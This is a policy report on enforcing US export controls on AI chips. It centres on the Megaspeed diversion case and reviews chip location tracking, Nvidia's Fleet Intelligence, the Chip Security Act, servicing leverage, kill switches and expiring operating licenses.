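Megaspeed has been scrutinized more than almost any other buyer of AI chips, but there is still no public proof of what happened to all its hardware. It started in 2023 as a spinoff from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. It supplied Nvidia chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

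| Date | Who checked | What they examined | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | US officials | A subsidiary's data center in Malaysia | Some chips were still in their boxes |
| June 2025 | BIS and Singapore law enforcement | Megaspeed's premises, with an interview of an executive | No findings published |
| By late 2025 | Nvidia | Data centers and separate warehouses | Chips had not gone to China |

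The boxed chips worried US officials because they are easy to ship elsewhere. But data centers often receive servers before they have the power or cooling to run them. UDN reports that the officials had no firm evidence of diversion.

Bloomberg's analysis of the customs records, reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, found that more than half of the 136,000 chips, or at least 68,000, were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States does not allow China to buy. When Nvidia's staff visited the data centers, they saw only a few thousand. An Nvidia official said the company had also checked warehouses but would not say whether the chips there made up the difference (also reported by Crypto News Navigator).

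Customs records can count a chip twice if it moves between countries, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Nvidia could have largely settled the question by publishing its count or letting BIS test a sample. If half of the 68,000 chips were missing, checking ten random serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip 99.9 percent of the time. Instead, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be".

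The government's investigation of Megaspeed moved slowly. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that Commerce handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents, but a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

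Another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed in about November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on the list. The chips could have come from an earlier order or from a reseller. In either case, a manufacturer's refusal to sell does not necessarily stop a customer from getting more of its chips.

On 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments described the investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement. They announced no criminal charges against the company, although prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

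Six days later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. A Commerce official said the other six all had links to Megaspeed, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not find that any diversion had occurred.

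This lower standard of proof is sensible because BIS may need to stop shipments before it can prove a crime. But if BIS can act on risk alone, it is hard to see why it took 26 months after the first visit to do so. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, publicly demanded an explanation for the delay.

### Chips in the right place, customers in the wrong one

Even if inspectors had found all of Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, they would not have known who was using them. The New York Times reported that the data centers appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Such remote access was not necessarily illegal under BIS's advice at the time.

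If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, exporters needed a license to ship it chips, even to Malaysia. Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. US investigators were examining alleged Chinese ownership, according to a Bloomberg summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*.

An inspector cannot verify the owner or the customers by looking at servers. Checking the owner requires company registers, shareholder agreements and evidence of who provided the money, while checking the customers requires contracts, payment records and login histories.

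Inspections should include an audit of the customer files, with its own random sample. An inspector could choose 30 accounts, trace who paid for them and compare the users' logins with their stated business. To enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS also needs to know how much computing power restricted-country companies use, which it cannot learn from a chip count.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

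Location software can check where a chip is during the months between visits. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

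**maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A 15-millisecond reply would put the limit at 2,250 kilometers, which would not rule out Hainan.

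The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Light travels through optical fiber at only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself add delays. If a chip 600 kilometers away connects through 900 kilometers of cable, the signal's round trip through the fiber takes 9 milliseconds. Processing adds another 2 milliseconds, so the calculated limit is 1,650 kilometers, almost three times the true distance.

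These errors all make the chip seem farther away. A slow network can cause a false alarm, but a smuggler in Shenzhen cannot make a signal reach Singapore faster than light. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server, or take control of the server. The scheme therefore depends on how well the chipmaker protects the keys and who runs the servers.

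Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server works better in some places than others. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was not in China. A server in Singapore could not show this for a chip in Hanoi. Using several servers narrows the area, but the method is generally better at placing a chip in a region than in a particular building.

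In a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, Brass and Aarne compared ways of locating chips and favored timed signals. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracked its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

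The method's biggest limitation is that it cannot show why a chip has not replied. The chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in China. BIS would have to decide how long an operator could leave a chip unresponsive before someone had to inspect it in person. Tens of thousands of Megaspeed's chips might have been in storage, and timed signals would not have located any that had no power.

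### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Operators install a small program on their servers to collect data on the chips' condition, integrity and inventory. The system combines this data with signal delays and other measurements to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

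The software was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Operators can use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep inspecting sites after delivery, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*.

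Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, but customs records attribute more than that to Megaspeed alone. The requirement was announced for neoclouds, so a telecom company or government ministry might not have to install the software.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. The company has an interest in avoiding a smuggling scandal, but it also wants to keep its customers. BIS would have much better evidence if it received alerts directly, ran some of the timing servers itself and chose which unresponsive chips to inspect.

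### Checking what the chips compute

Some rules depend on what the chips are used for, such as the training ban reported for Microsoft's 2024 license in the UAE and the November 2026 exception for recommender systems. To check compliance with these rules, BIS needs to tell one kind of computing from another.

Cloud companies can do some of this checking without reading a customer's data. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies could use technical information about their customers' computing to help identify the training of large models. A customer that keeps 700 chips working together for three months, with heavy traffic between them, is more likely to be training a large model than running a shop's recommendation system. But a customer that knew what the cloud company was looking for could disguise the training by splitting it into smaller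 jobs or adding unrelated tasks.

Shavit proposed a stricter method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trains, each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the training. If the results matched the fingerprints, the inspectors would have good evidence that the developer's record was accurate.

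Shavit's method would be much harder to falsify than a log file, but it would require changes to the chips. Inspectors would also need either access to a developer's most valuable secrets or a secure place to rerun the training without taking copies. The method was a research design, not a product that an operator in Abu Dhabi could install. Even a perfect version would show what a customer had trained but not whether the customer had secretly trained it for someone else.

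For the next few years, ordinary usage records will probably be more useful to BIS if it can verify them independently. For example, an operator could send a copy of its logs to an outside auditor each day, so that it could not rewrite them before an inspection.

### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. It would cover chips sent to any foreign country, so it could apply to the companies on BIS's UAE list, which need no license.

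The Commerce Department would choose the method. The options include periodic inspections, company statements about where their chips are, and location signals like those described above, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says inspections would suit sites not connected to the internet.

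This flexibility is reasonable, but some options are much easier to fake than others. A smuggler can sign a false statement in a minute but would have to steal a key from a chip to fake a timed signal. If Commerce accepted statements alone, the law would add little to the paperwork exporters already collect.

Rehman compares the bill's original deadlines with those in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026:

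| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic method of checking | 180 days after the law passes | One year |
| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Finish studying stronger methods | One year | Two years |
| Require stronger methods that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the study |

If Congress passed the March version in December 2026, the basic method might not be required until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but the bill would not require one. Such a record would be very useful because an inspector needs a reliable list before drawing a sample.

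The early draft also included protections for chip owners. It avoided mandatory "kill switches" and excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Commerce would also have had to ensure that the new mechanisms did not create security flaws that hackers could exploit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations argued that the technology should be validated at a global scale before the government required it. The bill's supporters called this a catch-22, because companies would have little reason to deploy the technology worldwide without a requirement. They also said working prototypes already existed on Nvidia's H100 chips.

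Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor who has designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more positive in private. He said its representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, since he is promoting the bill. But two weeks after his interview, Nvidia began requiring foreign neoclouds to use location software. It is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when the largest chipmaker already offers it for more than 100,000 chips. Calling it "untested" is more defensible, because Nvidia has shown that it can locate chips for cooperative customers, which is much easier than catching a smuggler who tampers with the hardware. Commerce could require the basic system now and pay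 independent researchers to try to defeat it.

Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version of the defense bill already included the act in November 2026, according to The Korea Times. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported putting chip restrictions in the final bill. The White House had given lawmakers technical comments on some of the chip measures but had not endorsed them.

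Negotiators were still working on the defense bill in late November. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* described location tracking as one of several proposals before Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Until a location-tracking measure passes, operators outside the United States have to use location software only if Nvidia, another supplier or a license requires it.

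## Servicing, software updates and spare parts as leverage

If a foreign data center breaks a condition after its chips arrive, revoking the exporter's license doesn't bring them back. BIS can impose penalties, but an operator with no assets in the United States may not pay them. The operator still depends on American companies for repairs, software and its next order of chips, which gives BIS leverage.

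### What a cluster needs after delivery

Nvidia's data center chips run only firmware, the basic software stored on a device, that carries Nvidia's digital signature. An operator therefore can't write its own fixes for faults in the firmware. It has more choice over the other things it needs:

| What the operator needs | What happens without it | Where else it could turn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | The installed version keeps running, with any faults | Copies of official updates |
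| Drivers and other software | Current programs keep working, but new ones may not | Copies from other customers |
| Security fixes | Hackers can exploit known flaws | Partial measures, such as limiting outside connections |
| Support contract | Engineers take longer to diagnose faults | Its own staff or independent engineers |
| Replacement boards | Broken servers stay idle | Secondhand parts and other broken servers |
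| Network switches | One failure can disconnect a group of servers | Other manufacturers, including Chinese ones |
| Next generation of chips | The cluster falls behind its competitors | Rentals, smugglers or weaker Chinese chips |

None of these losses would immediately stop a working cluster. Withholding security fixes is also a poor penalty because it would expose innocent customers and any US model weights at the site to hackers.

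### When repairing a chip becomes illegal

The tenth general prohibition in BIS's *Part 736* forbids anyone to sell, finance, move, use or service an item if they know that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No license exception overrides this ban, and it applies without an order from BIS. If a data center in Malaysia illegally sends servers to Shenzhen, a technician who knows about it can't lawfully repair them, and the new owner can't lawfully use them.

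The ban does little if the vendor doesn't know about the violation. Nvidia might recognize the serial number of a stolen chip sent in for repair, but it couldn't tell from the number that the operator had rented the chip to a prohibited customer. The ban also requires a violation, so if BIS revokes a license only because US policy has changed, vendors can still service the chips they lawfully delivered, though they may need permission to send parts.

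BIS has been reluctant to cut off data centers suddenly. In May 2026, when it reaffirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses for advanced chips, it said that "bona fide" data center operators could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide" or say when it might give further notice.

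Exporters can often send replacement parts without a new license. The conditions are in eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations:

- The original export must have been lawful, and nobody may have violated its conditions.
- Each new part must replace one old part and must not improve the equipment's performance.
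- Someone must destroy the old part or promptly return it to the supplier.
- The exporter can't build up a stock of spares abroad, but it can replenish one that BIS authorized with the original equipment.

A part can be a circuit board with components mounted on it, so a replacement GPU board for a server probably qualifies. In July 2026, eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* still allowed exporters to use the exception for replacement parts for AI chips, even when the recipient was a Chinese company. A similar exception covers software updates, but eCFR limits it to fixing errors in software that was lawfully exported to the same recipient.

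BIS can make the parts exception unavailable to a particular site by stating in the original license that every replacement part will need a license. This would give officials a reason to review the site again long after delivery. Applying separately for each broken board would be very burdensome, but BIS could license a year's expected repairs at once and refuse to license the next year's if the operator violated the license conditions.

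### How fast a cluster would wear out

Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how many chips an operator would lose without replacements. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, the yearly rate was:

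**2.3 × 365 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 10.5 interruptions per 100 GPUs**

Faults in the GPUs, including their memory, caused about 32 percent of the interruptions. If each fault destroyed one chip, the cluster would lose about 3 percent of its chips a year. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, which is a much higher rate, at 29 failures per 100 GPUs a year. If GPU faults again made up 32 percent of failures and each destroyed one chip, the cluster would lose about 9 percent of its chips a year.

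Meta's older figures fall between these two rates. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is about 17 interruptions from all causes a year per 100 GPUs.

For an operator that starts with 10,000 working chips and gets no replacements, the two loss rates give these results:

| Time since the cut-off | Chips left at 3 percent a year | Chips left at 9 percent a year |
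|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9,700 | 9,100 |
| 3 years | 9,130 | 7,540 |
| 5 years | 8,590 | 6,240 |

Both rates probably overstate the losses, because many faults don't destroy a chip. At ByteDance, restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs, according to *Leto* (2026). In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73 percent. One bad machine can also cause repeated interruptions. Meta traced 37 interruptions from calculation errors to seven servers. But the estimates leave out faults in the connections between devices, some of which involved GPUs, and an older cluster might fail more often than these did.

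A cut-off would affect whole servers sooner than it affected the GPU count. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. An operator without vendor support could fix one broken server with working parts from another, but would gradually run out of servers to dismantle. Network switches would be less of a problem. At Alibaba, only 0.051 percent of the switches that connect servers had a critical error or crash each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

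Very large training runs would suffer first, because one failed GPU can stop all the others. Meta's engineers calculated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover, would spend only 44 percent of its time training. They raised this to 80 percent by dividing the cluster into groups, so the others could continue while one recovered. An operator cut off from support could do the same, or use its chips for smaller jobs.

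For a company competing with the leading AI developers, obsolescence matters more than breakdowns. Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, has about seven times the TPP of the A100 from 2020. At that pace, a chip's computing power falls by more than a third each year relative to the newest chip. But the old chip still works as well as before, so a military laboratory that only wants to run a trained AI model could keep using it for years.

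### The experience with chipmaking tools

BIS restricts spare parts more tightly for chipmaking tools than for AI chips. Under the July 2026 eCFR text, exporters could not use the license exceptions for parts or bug fixes to supply certain listed tools in China. They needed a license unless they qualified for a narrow exception for government use.

American toolmakers have abruptly stopped servicing Chinese chip plants before. After BIS tightened its controls in October 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that two of them, KLA and Lam Research, had stopped supporting installed machines at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chipmaker. They also withdrew staff from its site. A year later, the research firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip in a consumer storage drive and called the chip the most advanced memory of its type on the market.

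YMTC's survival doesn't show that American servicing is worthless, because the company may have had parts in storage and could still buy some equipment and services from suppliers outside the United States. But chipmaking tools need constant cleaning, calibration and new parts, while a server can run for months with little attention. If losing vendor support did not stop YMTC from making advanced chips, a similar loss is unlikely to shut down a data center quickly.

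### Refusing the next order

Refusing new chips is a much stronger penalty for an operator that is still waiting for most of them, as Humain was after its first approval. But it is hard to cut off supply completely. Chips kept reaching Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to it. When BIS blacklisted the company in November 2026, it left out a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, argued that as a result the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The omission may matter more for weaker chips and ordinary foreign-made equipment.

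Malaysia's government said it would tell data centers there not to host or serve Megaspeed or the six other listed companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. BIS can't do this. A large cluster needs a building, electricity and a network connection, so a host government can stop a company from running one much faster than a parts embargo can.

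Nvidia also has its own commercial penalties. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that cloud companies must join Fleet Intelligence to keep their official partner status. Losing that status should matter to companies that advertise it, but not to smugglers.

Smugglers already expect no support from the manufacturer. In March 2026, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it "does not provide any service or support" for diverted systems. People in China buy them anyway, and independent engineers can fix many of them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one could repair as many as 500 a month. Without official support, smuggled chips are less reliable and more expensive to run, but this clearly hasn't made smuggling pointless.

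### The dispute over kill switches

Withholding support leaves a chip running, whereas a kill switch would let someone disable it remotely. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, and no public evidence contradicts this, but the idea has already caused trouble in China.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it sold there. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature". The regulator did not name the experts or publish technical evidence in its statement.

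American proposals had made the suspicion easier to believe. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that one lawmaker wanted chips to have location checks and "boot restrictions", which could stop them from starting. The Chip Security Act did not require kill switches, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that it left open that possibility.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His main example was the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made people distrust it. Reber accepted optional software that the owner controls, but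 compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

This is a strong argument against any secret switch, and against a public one that could disable every chip at once. Nvidia's processors also work in medical scanners and air traffic systems, where a sudden shutdown could kill people. The argument is weaker against a limit that BIS discloses and imposes only on data center chips, as a condition of sale. Nvidia already has to guard its firmware-signing keys, and someone who stole them could also do serious damage.

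### Operating licenses that expire

Some researchers want chips to stop working unless their owners regularly renew an operating license. The license would be a digital code from the manufacturer or a regulator, separate from the export license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each code unlocks a fixed amount of computing. When the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets another code.

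On an H100, a license for 1.6 × 10^22 operations would last about 90 days at full speed, or longer if the chip sat idle at times. If inspectors found that an operator had resold some of its chips, the issuer could refuse to renew the licenses for the rest. Those chips would stop working once they had used up their current licenses, so refusing renewal would act much like a delayed kill switch, without anyone having to send a shutdown command.

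Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding a basic version to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need three fairly common security features:

- They must reject firmware that lacks the maker's signature, or the operator could write a version that skips the license check.
- They must refuse to go back to older firmware, which would not contain the check.
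- They need protected memory for the license records, so that the operator can't reset them and use the same license again.

An operator with something to hide would not install the update. To prevent this, BIS could require the new firmware on chips before export, or require an operator to update its old chips before receiving more. Neither requirement would reach the smuggled chips already in China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes periodic authorization, acknowledges that such measures can't provide perfect security and presents them as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

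Petrie suggests that manufacturers might be able to sell chips with expiring licenses to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. This is the best commercial argument for expiring licenses, since a buyer might prefer a restricted chip to none. But a hacker, a technical failure or a political dispute could interfere with the license system and stop a data center whose operator had followed every rule.

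### The risk of driving buyers away

Buyers can worry about a kill switch without seeing evidence of one. China's regulator also questioned Nvidia about its location software, even though installing it was optional, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Like the worry about tampering with H200s, this suspicion gave Beijing another reason to favor Huawei.

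Buyers in friendly countries have fewer reasons to switch, because no other supplier can yet offer comparable chips in the same quantities. They will still notice how Washington treats other customers. A careful operator has little to fear if BIS cuts off parts or future orders only after a serious, proven breach. But if BIS does so to win an unrelated trade dispute, even an operator that has kept every promise will want a second supplier.

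BIS could reduce this risk by stating in each license which breaches would cause the operator to lose its spare parts, software updates or next delivery. An operator in Riyadh might reasonably accept losing all three for selling servers to China, but it would be much less willing to lose them because the US and Saudi governments had quarreled over oil prices.
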